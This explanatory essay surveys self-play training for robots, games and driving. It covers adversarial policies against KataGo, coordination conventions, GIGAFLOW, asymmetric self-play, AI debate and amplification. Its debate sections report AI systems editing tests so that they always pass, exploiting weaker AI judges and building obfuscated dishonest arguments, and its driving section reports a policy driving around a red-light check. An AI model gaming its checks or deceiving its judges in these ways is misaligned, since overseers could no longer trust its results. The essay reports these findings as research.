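Ramachandran and colleagues compared three ways of choosing opponents for their KLASK robot. Playing only against the best previous policy made training unstable, which they attribute to a lack of variety. Choosing at random from a pool of past policies worked about as well as favouring recent ones. When favouring recent policies, they made each policy 90% as likely to be chosen as the next newer one, so a policy ten places back was about 35% as likely as the newest. The comparison supports keeping a pool, but it is brief, and they report no win rates for the three methods.

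The league for the Zurich drones had a more varied pool of strategies because it included policies trained in other ways. But a robot still gets no practice against a trick that no policy finds in training.

### How a weaker program beat a superhuman one

Go provides the clearest evidence of this problem because its simulator is exact, so an unexpected defeat cannot come from bad physics. KataGo, a Go program trained largely by self-play, became far stronger than any human player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat KataGo.

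The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. The attacker won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that played without searching ahead. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, more than twice as many as AlphaGo Zero in training, the attacker still won 973 of 1,000 games.

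The attacker learned to exploit one weakness that KataGo's usual opponents, mostly copies of itself, had not exposed. It is not a strong Go player in general. Games against those usual opponents could show that KataGo was improving, but not that it was safe against every strategy.

KataGo's developers then trained it on examples of the attack. The original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games against an updated network from May 2023 when KataGo did not search, and none of 400 when KataGo examined 600 positions per move. But the researchers trained their attacker further until it beat the updated network too. It still formed a ring of stones, but at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. In one published game, it won even though KataGo examined 100,000 positions per move.

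The researchers had also found a simpler attack that depended on when KataGo passed its turn, which they could block with a manual fix. They called it an open problem to make a program immune to the ring attack without weakening its play. These results date from 2023, so they do not show whether current Go programs have the same weakness.

A physical robot might have similar blind spots, and they could be harder to find. The attacker could play KataGo thousands of times, whereas a person facing Ace gets only a few matches. Engineers could look for them by freezing the robot's policy and training an attacker against it in the simulator. If the attacker wins, they can add its strategy to the training pool, provided it also works in reality. If the attacker loses, a longer search or a different attacker might still succeed, as the second attack on KataGo did.

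### From a simulated win rate to a real one

A simulated win rate is good evidence that one policy plays better than another against the same opponents in the same physics, but it cannot show how well either would play against people. Ramachandran and colleagues ran simulated tournaments between KLASK policies trained with different rewards. The best policy had an Elo rating of about 1,283, and the policy rewarded only for the result of the game had about 1,240. With that difference, the best policy should win about 56% of games between them.

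On the real board, the KLASK robot scored consistently against opponents that stood still or moved at random. It then won one of ten short games against a recreational human player. With so few games, its true win rate against that player could be as high as about 45%, but the result shows it was not yet a strong player.

The robot's main problem seems to have been physical, and a better opponent pool would not have fixed it. The robot often moved in the right direction but missed the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 centimetres, partly because the striker lags behind the magnet when the magnet changes direction.

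Engineers can separate the two causes by changing one thing at a time. The KLASK machine has a robot on each side, so a trained policy could play the opponents it trained against on the real board. If it beats them in simulation but not on the board, the cause is the difference in physics. If it beats them in both places but loses to people, those opponents probably did not play enough like people. Skild AI could run the same comparison with two humanoids.

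## Why winning is a poor guide outside two-sided contests

A football robot may face people who play unlike any opponent it met in training. In a two-sided contest, game theory limits how much this can hurt a perfect player. Most physical work is not a contest, so the limit does not apply.

### What a two-sided contest guarantees

Let u(a, b) be the average result for a player who uses strategy a against an opponent who uses b. In a symmetric zero-sum game, both players have the same options and u(a, b) = −u(b, a), so every strategy averages 0 against a copy of itself.

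Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose that a strategy p is in equilibrium with its own copy. No other strategy b can then do better against p than p does, so

u(b, p) ≤ u(p, p) = 0

For the player who uses p, this means that u(p, b) ≥ 0. That player does not lose on average to anyone, people included.

This is why a policy that improves against itself can also improve in general. If training continues until no strategy beats the policy on average, it won't lose on average to opponents it never trained against either. Two runs may find different equilibrium strategies, but it doesn't matter which, because neither can beat the other on average.

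The guarantee is only that a player will not lose on average. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even against someone who always plays rock, although always playing paper would win every round.

Practical self-play only approximates an equilibrium. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) measures the shortfall as exploitability, the most that a player could gain by switching to another strategy. A strategy with exploitability ε can lose by up to ε on average. For one standard algorithm, the number of rounds needed to reach ε grows at worst with 1/ε², so halving ε can take four times as many rounds. This result applies to the average of all the strategies used in those rounds, not to the last one. Proofs of this kind do not cover the approximations that large neural networks make. KataGo was superhuman at Go but still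 far from an equilibrium, and it lost to a much weaker program trained to attack it.

In a zero-sum game, a person's mistake also doesn't hurt the program playing against them, but in a cooperative game it can hurt both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the program chooses a move that earns it 3 points if the person replies well, but the person replies badly and the program gets 7. In the cooperative game, the two share a score. The program chooses a move that earns them 8 if the person replies well, but the person replies badly and they get 1, the worst result in the game.

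### Which side of the road to drive on

Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. Each gets 1 if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and 0 otherwise. Either arrangement is an equilibrium and gives both drivers the maximum score.

If a policy starts by driving on the right 51% of the time, choosing right earns an average of 0.51 with its copy and choosing left earns 0.49. Training makes right more common, which makes it more rewarding, until the policy always drives on the right. A policy that starts at 49% ends up always driving on the left. Each policy then scores a perfect 1 with its own copy.

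If each training run settles on a side at random, policies from two runs match half the time and score 0.5 on average, no better than tossing coins. Longer training doesn't help, because each run already has the highest possible score. People already have a convention, so a policy scores either 1 or 0 with them, depending on whether it learned the same one, and its self-play score is the same in both cases. If a task needs five such choices to match, the chance that two independent runs succeed together falls to 1 in 32.

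Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) note in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that separately trained self-play policies are often incompatible in this way, whereas people who reason independently can often find compatible ones. The drones that coordinated only with their training partners had a similar problem.

One fix, from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), changes self-play so that a policy cannot rely on arbitrary choices. It uses the symmetries of a task, the ways of relabelling it that leave it unchanged. In an example with invented numbers, two robots have to meet at one of six doors. Meeting at any of five identical doors gives a reward of 1, and meeting at the sixth, which is red, gives 0.9. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the five, so robots from separate training runs may well wait at different doors. Other-play shuffles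 the partner's labels for the identical doors during training. Choosing one of them then gives an average reward of only 0.2, so every run learns to go to the red door.

The researchers tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier Hanabi programs that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a convention no person would immediately understand. Policies trained with other-play could cooperate with unfamiliar programs and with people.

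However, someone has to supply the symmetries that other-play uses. Treutlein and colleagues also show that other-play can leave several incompatible policies tied for best, with no consistent way to choose between them. Driving on the left and driving on the right are mirror images, so a robot can't work out from symmetry alone which side people use.

### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll and colleagues tested cooperation between programs and people in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. Some of the five kitchen layouts made the cooks get in each other's way, and others forced them to divide the work.

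For each layout, they collected about 16 games between pairs of people. They trained a model of human play on half of the data and a separate stand-in for a person, used only in tests, on the other half. One agent practised with copies of itself. Another started the same way, then gradually switched to practising with the model of human play.

The self-play agent scored very well when paired with a copy of itself. When paired with the stand-in for a human, it struggled to match an agent that imitated people. The agent that had practised with the human model did much better, although that model was so crude that it needed a rule to stop it getting stuck.

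The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent in all five layouts. In three layouts, the agent trained with the human model scored higher than both the self-play agent and a variant trained with a population of partners. In the other two, it roughly matched the better of them. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the stand-in used in simulation could not do.

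Those habits are like choosing which side of the road to drive on. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually expected everyone to go round in a particular direction for each part of the job. People had no fixed direction, so the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only the top pot, and stood waiting for soup from it while their human partner filled the bottom one.

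Practice with a human model might help only because it exposes the agent to more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely, since training with a population should also add variety and had the same problem, but they do not rule it out. A later paper, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), gives the idea some support. In its study, 25 people played in the ring-shaped kitchen with four agents, and only the agent trained on a varied set of conventions beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner. A robot that can follow many conventions may not need to know in advance which one its partner uses.

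### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

The guarantee requires two players as well as a zero-sum score. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. One player's gain always comes at the others' expense, but two players can both gain at the expense of the remaining five. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that the game is designed so that no player can win without help. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to recognise offers of help from each other's moves.

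Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program called DORA by self-play, without human game data or shaping rewards. They first used a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which keeps the map and nearly all the rules of the full game. DORA became superhuman at it, even though a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn.

They also trained DORA for the full game and had it play alongside agents that had learned from human games. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the first neural network of that kind, which learned from more than 150,000 games between people. A single human-trained agent did extremely badly in games with six copies of DORA, but a single copy of DORA also underperformed in games with six human-trained agents.

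The results suggest that each group had its own conventions and that an outsider did badly in either group. If DORA were simply a better player, it should have done well in both tests, and if it were simply worse, the lone human-trained agent should have done well. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play alone may not be enough for superhuman play in the full game, though their evidence comes from programs trained on human games, not from matches with people. They also note that similar methods had worked well in six-player poker, so self-play can succeed without the guarantee.

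### Penalising distance from human behaviour

Researchers can give self-play a reason to prefer human conventions. They first train a policy h to imitate people, then have the new policy π maximise

average reward − λ · D(π, h)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one policy is from another. For a single decision, it is the sum of π(a) · log(π(a)/h(a)) over the possible actions a. When λ = 0, the method is ordinary self-play, and as λ grows, the policy gets closer to pure imitation.

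Suppose the recordings show people driving on the right 99% of the time and on the left 1%. A policy that always drives on the right has a divergence of log(1/0.99), about 0.01, and one that always drives on the left has a divergence of log(1/0.01), about 4.6. If self-play has settled on the left, a car that stays on the left earns 1 − 4.6λ, and a car that switches to the right alone earns about 0. The policy therefore switches to the right if λ is above about 0.22.

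Suppose there is also a better way to merge into traffic, worth an extra 0.5, which only 1 driver in 100 uses. The penalty for always merging this way is again 4.6λ, so the policy adopts it only if λ is below about 0.11. Any penalty strong enough to undo the wrong convention therefore also blocks the better merge. The formula penalizes a rare action equally whether it is rare because it breaks a convention or because few people have thought of it. The penalty is weaker where people differ. If half of them merge early and half late, the penalty for always merging early is only 0.69λ.

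Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, applied a penalty of this kind to chess, Go, Hanabi and Diplomacy. In Diplomacy, the method predicted human moves at least as well as imitation and played substantially better, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022).

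### GIGAFLOW and the rules of driving

Driving is mostly a matter of coordination. The strongest evidence that self-play can succeed at it, despite what these results might suggest, comes from Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained in a simulator called GIGAFLOW, without recordings of human driving. The same network controlled up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in each simulated town. The full run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

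The policy beat the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, including systems built specifically for each one. The other vehicles in these tests followed simple rules or recorded human routes instead of being driven by copies of the policy. On a benchmark built from Waymo's recordings, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. By the researchers' own count, only five of these were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

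The figure of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents is weaker evidence, because every vehicle in that test ran the same policy with its settings turned towards safety. The result corresponds to scoring 1 with one's own copy on the narrow road, and does not show how often the policy would crash among people.

The policy did not learn human traffic conventions from a bare instruction to arrive safely. The researchers gave it a reward with nine terms:

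| Term | Effect |
|---|---|
| Goal | Rewards reaching waypoints and the destination |
| Collision | Penalises hitting vehicles or pedestrians, more heavily at high speed |
| Off-road | Penalises leaving the road |
| Comfort | Penalises harsh acceleration and sudden changes in it |
| Lane | Rewards driving in the lane's marked direction, parallel to it and near its centre |
| Velocity | Rewards forward progress |
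| Reverse | Penalises reversing |
| Stop line | Penalises crossing a stop line at a red light |
| Timestep | Takes off a little at every step, except while the vehicle is stationary |

The lane term determines which side of the road the policy drives on. The map gives each lane a direction, and the policy gets a higher reward for following it.

The researchers drew the weights of the reward terms at random for each simulated driver, so some drivers were cautious, others ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. The policy was given its own weights but not those of other drivers, so it had to cope with many kinds of driver. The researchers also made some drivers blind to other vehicles at times and others brake without warning. This variety probably helped the policy to drive among drivers that were not copies of itself.

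The researchers penalized running red lights but still had to keep the lights short. Suppose a goal worth 1 lies just beyond a red light, the penalty is 0.5, and rewards lose 1% of their value every 0.3 seconds. Running the light earns 0.5. Waiting 10 seconds earns about 0.72, but waiting a minute earns only about 0.13, so a policy that discounts later rewards this steeply learns to run long lights. The researchers capped red lights at 10 seconds in training, and report that the policy still waited at the longer lights it occasionally met in the benchmarks.

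Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic, but *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of laborious reward design. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the reward's nine terms are far fewer than the rules in a traffic code, but people who knew how cars should behave had to choose them. GIGAFLOW therefore shows that self-play can produce good driving outside a zero-sum game when designers write some of the conventions into the reward. It does not answer Knox and colleagues' concerns about driving rewards, and all the tests took place in simulation.

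### Conventions that the reward left out

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), at the University of Tartu in Estonia, tried to build a similar system for their own city. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, they trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu with much the same kinds of reward. Their better-studied policy practised for 57 simulated years and scored 29 out of 100 on one benchmark, compared with GIGAFLOW's 93. The Tartu policy had about a tenth as many parameters and much less practice, so the gap does not show that GIGAFLOW's method fails in general.

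The group's own tests are more informative, because they checked whether cars gave way correctly as well as whether they collided. In each of 63 scenarios, one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another on a side road with a give-way line. Both cars ran the same policy, and they never collided. But in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. When the researchers hid the lines from the cars, the behaviour changed in only one scenario. The policy had learned its own convention for avoiding collisions with its copy, which would be dangerous among human drivers who expect cars on the side road to wait.

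Some rules emerged without a reward. When a car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it moved to the correct lane in all but one of 128 scenarios. The policy was less consistent at crossings, where it stopped for only 39% of pedestrians waiting at the kerb. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it drove in front of them in 15% of cases and usually passed behind them instead of stopping.

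The policy also exploited a gap in the penalty for red lights. The simulator checked only whether a car crossed the stop line in its own lane, so the policy sometimes drove around the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others happened because the benchmark and the training simulator defined a violation differently.

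Sisask and colleagues suggest closing the red-light loophole with another penalty. Giving way is harder because they have not found a general rule a program could use to decide whether a car yielded. They propose learning such behaviour from human data.

### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tested this idea with a much simpler reward: +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They trained one policy by self-play alone and others with a penalty for departing from a small imitation policy. They measured this departure as the divergence from the imitation policy to the new one, which mainly penalises the new policy for ruling out actions that people take. Each policy trained on about 63 simulated years of driving.

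In the test, the policy controlled one car in 10,000 unfamiliar scenarios while all other road users repeated their recorded movements.

| Human driving data | Collisions at fault | Left the road | Reached the destination without either kind of incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
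| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

The last column counts all collisions, including those that other road users caused. Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but the car left the road more often, so its overall success rate hardly changed. The remaining collisions were milder. Among policies trained without human data, 23% of at-fault collisions involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2% for the human-regularised policy.

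The human data also made the driving less hurried. Cars took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scenario instead of 3.8, kept larger gaps and cut in less. A score for similarity to human driving rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and did not improve with more. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving scored higher, at 0.755, but caused collisions in 1.6% of scenarios, so driving like a person is not enough to drive safely.

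The recorded road users cannot react to the car, so the test does not show how people would respond to it. On the 200 hardest scenarios, the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well the results would transfer to real roads.

Other groups are extending the approach. *SPACeR* (2025) describes self-play in which a large model of human driving supplies part of the reward. Most of this work gives the policy the exact positions of nearby vehicles, but *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) presents a version that learns from simulated camera views. PlusAI, which develops autonomous trucks, says in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that it uses self-play to prepare them for rare and dangerous interactions.

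### Sharing a kitchen

A robot that tidies a kitchen alone has no opponent, and training against a copy of itself would not show whether the kitchen is tidy. Self-play could still help robots learn to share the space. In simulation, two copies could practise passing each other with hot pans, handing over plates and taking turns at the sink, much as simulated cars practise merging. They would have far more near-collisions than anyone could safely record with real robots. To work with people, they would also need to train with partners that move as people do, or with a penalty for straying from human habits.

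A person also has preferences that the score may leave out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from *Overcooked* in which a person dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. The agent, trained with partners who all pursued the game's score in different ways, ignored this and added onions, and the mixed soup was worth nothing. The paper recommends training with partners who have varied preferences, even ones that lower the score, but someone must then work out which preferences people are likely to have.

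Thirty minutes of driving can convey useful conventions because drivers share them, but households store things in different places. Suppose two copies of a kitchen robot earn a reward of 1 whenever one puts the salt away and the other finds it. They can get a perfect score by agreeing on any of six cupboards, but if they settle on one at random, there is only a one-in-six chance that it's where the owner keeps the salt. The robots could learn the right cupboard from a recording of the owner cooking, or by asking her. More practice with each other would only make them faster at fetching the salt from the cupboard they had already chosen.

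## Turning a task without a score into a game

Several research groups have tried to keep the benefits of self-play for tasks that nobody has written a score for, such as tidying a kitchen, by inventing a contest that always produces a winner. The contest's value depends on how closely winning matches what people want.

### One policy sets a goal and another has to reach it

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, proposed a game for two policies, Alice and Bob, that take turns controlling the same robot or game character. Alice acts for a while and stops. In one version the simulator then resets, and Bob has to reach the state in which Alice stopped. In the other, Bob has to undo what Alice did. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are, up to a constant factor,

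Bob: −t_B

Alice: max(0, t_B − t_A)

If Bob fails, t_B is the time left in the episode after Alice's turn. In a 100-step episode, Alice earns 90 − 10 = 80 for a task that takes Alice 10 steps and that Bob fails, but only 60 − 40 = 20 if the task takes Alice 40 steps. Alice therefore does best by setting the simplest tasks that Bob cannot yet do, which are the ones Bob is most likely to learn next.

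Sukhbaatar and colleagues also show that if the two policies reach an equilibrium, Bob must know the quickest route from any state to any other. If Bob were slower than necessary on some route, Alice could earn a reward by setting that task and doing it the quickest way. The argument covers settings with finitely many states and predictable moves. The game also needs a simulator that can reset, or actions that Bob can reverse, such as moving a plate but not breaking it.

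*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) applied the idea to a simulated robot arm at a table. Alice gets a fixed number of steps, 100 in the experiments with one or two blocks, and might use them to stack two blocks in the middle of the table. The simulator records each block's position and rotation as the goal, then gives Bob that goal and the original scene. Bob earns 1 point for each block it gets within 4 centimetres and about 11 degrees of the goal, and 5 more when every block is in place. Alice earns 1 point for any valid goal and 5 more if Bob fails. If Bob places only one of the two blocks correctly before time runs out, Bob gets 1 point and Alice gets 6.

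Bob then trains on the recording of Alice's successful attempt, using behaviour cloning. Every goal comes with such a recording, because Alice can only set a goal by reaching it. When the researchers removed the copying, Bob failed every test task.

OpenAI ran all the experiments in simulation and tested Bob on tasks that people had designed and kept out of training. With one or two blocks, Bob learned to push, flip, lift and stack. Policies that trained directly on the test tasks, with a hand-designed progression from easy to hard, never learned to lift or stack. In a larger experiment with up to ten objects, a single policy completed many arrangements of unfamiliar objects, including a place setting with a plate, a knife, a spoon and two forks. It had trouble with rolling balls, curved pieces and towers of more than three blocks.

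Alice's method guarantees that each goal is achievable, but not that anyone wants it. The rules require only that at least one object has moved and that none has fallen off the table. Alice would therefore be rewarded for stacking wine glasses on a child's homework if Bob could not do the same. The designers had to add a penalty of 3 points for goals outside the area that the robot could see and reach. Such a goal still earns Alice 1 − 3 + 5 = 3 points if Bob fails, compared with 1 point for a proper goal that Bob reaches. Once Bob can reach every proper goal, Alice has an incentive to move objects out of range.

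People specify what they want mainly after training, when they give Bob a goal. For the place setting, a person decided where the forks belong. This is much less work than writing a reward for tidiness, but a goal describes only the final arrangement, not how Bob should reach it, such as by putting the plate down gently.

### Programs that generate the practice

Alice can only rearrange what the designers put on the table, but other methods also generate the environment. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes PAIRED, a 2020 method in which one player designs an environment, such as a maze, and two others try to solve it. The first player's reward is the difference between the two solvers' rewards, so that player gains nothing from an impossible maze in which both fail. People still have to supply the solvers' reward for reaching the exit.

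Newer systems have language models write the tasks. The survey describes Eureka, in which a model writes the code for a reward and revises it after seeing the results in a simulator. It also describes OMNI-EPIC, in which a model writes both an environment and the test for when the task is finished. OMNI-EPIC then keeps the tasks that another model considers learnable and new. *Real2Worlds2Real* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent to build simulated copies and variations of real scenes, then runs the trained policies on real robots.

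Human intent enters these systems through people's instructions and the language model's training text. That text probably includes a good deal about homework and wine glasses, so the model has information about ordinary wishes that Alice lacks, but it does not use this information reliably. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025), a language model wrote rewards from a text description of a machine and its task, and worked out from the same description how to measure success. The average reward it wrote failed, and finding good ones took several runs. Anything the description leaves out may be missing from both the reward and the measure used to check it.

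*RoboPlayground* (2026) notes that most systems of this kind are built to produce varied training data, not to evaluate robots. Training in a thousand generated kitchens would help a robot cope with an unfamiliar one, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as tidy in each.

### Learning skills from an unrelated game

In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead use games to produce movements that a person can later use for something else. Their simulated robots play sumo, fencing, air hockey or boxing against frozen earlier versions of themselves.

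Each player has two policies. The upper policy observes the whole game and picks one of five or six numbered skills every ten steps. The lower policy turns that number into motor commands, using only information about the robot's own body. Both receive the game's reward, and the lower policy also receives a bonus when another network can identify the active skill from the robot's movements. Without this bonus, the robot could learn to win without organising its movements into separate skills. The game's reward is also needed because skills that differ only in a slight twitch could satisfy the bonus.

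After training, a person replaces the upper policy and presses a key for each skill. Five people, two of whom worked on the paper, steered a four-legged robot and a humanoid through mazes and used the four-legged one to push a cube. None of these tasks had appeared in training. After no more than five minutes of practice, people succeeded in at least 84% of attempts on each task. These tests were also in simulation.

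The rules of the game include nothing about mazes. The person at the keyboard supplies the purpose, one key press at a time. However, the designers decide which skills are worth having when they choose the game. Rho and colleagues say that a few lines of code can specify a game's rules, but their boxing reward has more than ten hand-written terms, including damage from punches, facing the opponent and avoiding collisions between the robot's own limbs. They also acknowledge that the game limits what the robot learns, and that boxing is unlikely to teach delicate handling. A designer could invent a race to stack glasses in which the first robot to break one loses. That might teach careful handling, but only because the designer wrote a penalty for breakage into the rules.

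### Two systems argue and a judge decides

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a game that could in principle apply to any question. Two AI systems defend opposing answers, and a human judge picks the more convincing one. The game is zero-sum, so developers can train both sides by self-play. People convey what they want through the question they ask and the judge's verdict.

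The proposal relies on judging being easier than doing. It also makes judging easier, because the opponent helps the judge find faults. If one system claims that a staircase is safe, its opponent needs to point to only one weak joint, and the judge needs to inspect only that joint. If an argument could develop in 10 ways at each of six turns, there would be a million possible arguments, but the judge would follow only the one that the debaters chose.

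*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the mathematical version of debate. With perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though it may need an enormous amount of time. Real debaters are not perfect, and a person is a less reliable judge than a program.

A dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument by splitting a false claim into many plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong, so that even an honest opponent who knows the conclusion is false cannot find the error. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes how theorists look for rules of debate that provably prevent such tricks. In one proposal, prover-estimator debate, one system breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The estimator can then express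 doubt without locating the exact mistake.

Better rules do not correct a judge's own biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studied debates in which one side's case included a cognitive bias. Judges chose that side in about 62% of cases. Noticing the bias did not seem to help, since judges who alluded to it chose the biased side as often as those who did not. Judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies chose the biased side in only 2 of 8 cases, but eight cases are too few to show much.

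Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people and several AI judges. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading the arguments. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, only moderately better than chance. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief, which helps explain the low starting point. Weighted voting among several judges reached 65.3%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not statistically significant.

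### What a checker adds

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and grid puzzles, where a program can check the answers. One model proposed an answer, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points out of 100, compared with hearing only from the proposer. In the other two it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them.

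Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong answers, and such approvals are the kind of error that training exploits. Removing the later rounds of argument had no measurable effect, so one independent criticism provided most of the benefit. Elasky and colleagues did not test whether further rounds help when the models train on the verdicts.

The judge never saw the correct answers, but the researchers needed them to measure how often it was wrong. Without such a check, a rise in approval could mean that the answers had improved, that the models had become more persuasive, or both. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training through debate made language models better at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the weaker model that judged them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model solved a problem,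 another criticised the solution, and the first model replied. This led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI judge's scores.

A checker can also be wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* notes that AI systems in slightly faulty programming environments often edit the tests so that they always pass. People can repair a test and rerun it on every earlier answer, but they can't do this with a judge's idea of a tidy kitchen.

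### Could a debate score physical work?

None of these experiments involved a robot, but a debate about one might go as follows. Two copies of a model study an hour-long video of a robot tidying a kitchen. One argues that the robot did well. The other points out that the robot swept a sheet of paper into the bin 41 minutes in, and the judge watches only ten seconds of the video to check this.

Earlier experiments give some reason to expect this to work. As Elasky and colleagues explain, debate helped when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see, and helped less when the judge could see it too. This suggests that the debaters were useful mainly for finding evidence. A person with no time to watch an hour of video is in much the same position as a judge who cannot see the passage.

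However, the debaters' arguments are limited by what was recorded. Without a force sensor, neither debater can know how hard the robot squeezed a glass, and the judge may side with the more confident one. A simulator has an exact record of every contact, so a program could check any claim about what happened, and the judge would only have to decide whether it mattered.

The judge's decision may have no correct answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested debate on subjective questions, for which researchers cannot calculate a judge's accuracy. Whether a worktop is tidy enough is one such question, unless its owner is the judge. The owner can't judge every attempt in a long run of self-play, so an AI model would give most of the verdicts, and it would have the same weaknesses as other reward models.

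### Replacing the tree search with a person

In his October 2017 essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano suggested another way to borrow from Go. His proposal, amplification, keeps AlphaGo Zero's loop between a network and a slower search, but replaces the search with some other way of using many copies of a model to reach a better judgement than one copy could. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) develops a version in which the training signal for a hard problem comes from combining solutions to easier parts of it. A person can combine the solutions that copies of the model produce.

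| Part of the loop | AlphaGo Zero | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Quick guess | The network's move probabilities | The model's immediate answer |
| Slower improvement | Tree search that calls the network many times | A person who divides the question and consults copies of the model |
| What the model learns to predict | The move the search chose | The answer the person put together |
| Outside check | The winner of the finished game | None |

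For the kitchen, the question might be whether the robot threw away anything that somebody wanted. The person could ask one copy of the model to list everything in the bin, and other copies to identify each item and who last used it. The person would then combine the answers into a verdict, and the model would learn to give that verdict directly.

Nothing in this process corresponds to the end of a game. Charlie Steiner pointed out in a comment on the essay that somebody wins a game of Go even if both players move at random, which gives AlphaGo Zero a signal that the amplified model lacks. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in this sense. If a verdict depends on ten answers, each independently right 95% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. The model would learn to repeat the mistakes, with no final result to check them against.

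Christiano hopes that a person who thinks for longer, with help, will still want the same things, so that the model can become more capable without its aims changing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay published by MIRI, an AI safety research institute, objects that a system can be harmful even if every part is well-intentioned, because each part may do its own small calculation without understanding what the whole is for. The difference between skill and good intentions hardly arises in Go. AlexMennen (2018) observes in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor* that people usually measure a Go program on a single scale.

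### Where the specification goes

A simple test of whether any of these games removes the specification problem is to imagine two owners, one who wants the cups in the left cupboard and one who wants them in the right. If the rules, goals, instructions and judge are the same for both homes, training cannot produce the right robot for each. Information about each owner's preference has to come from a person at some point.

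| Method | Players | What wins | Where human intent enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric self-play | Goal setter and goal solver | Setting a goal the other misses, or reaching it | Rules for valid goals, then the goals people give after training |
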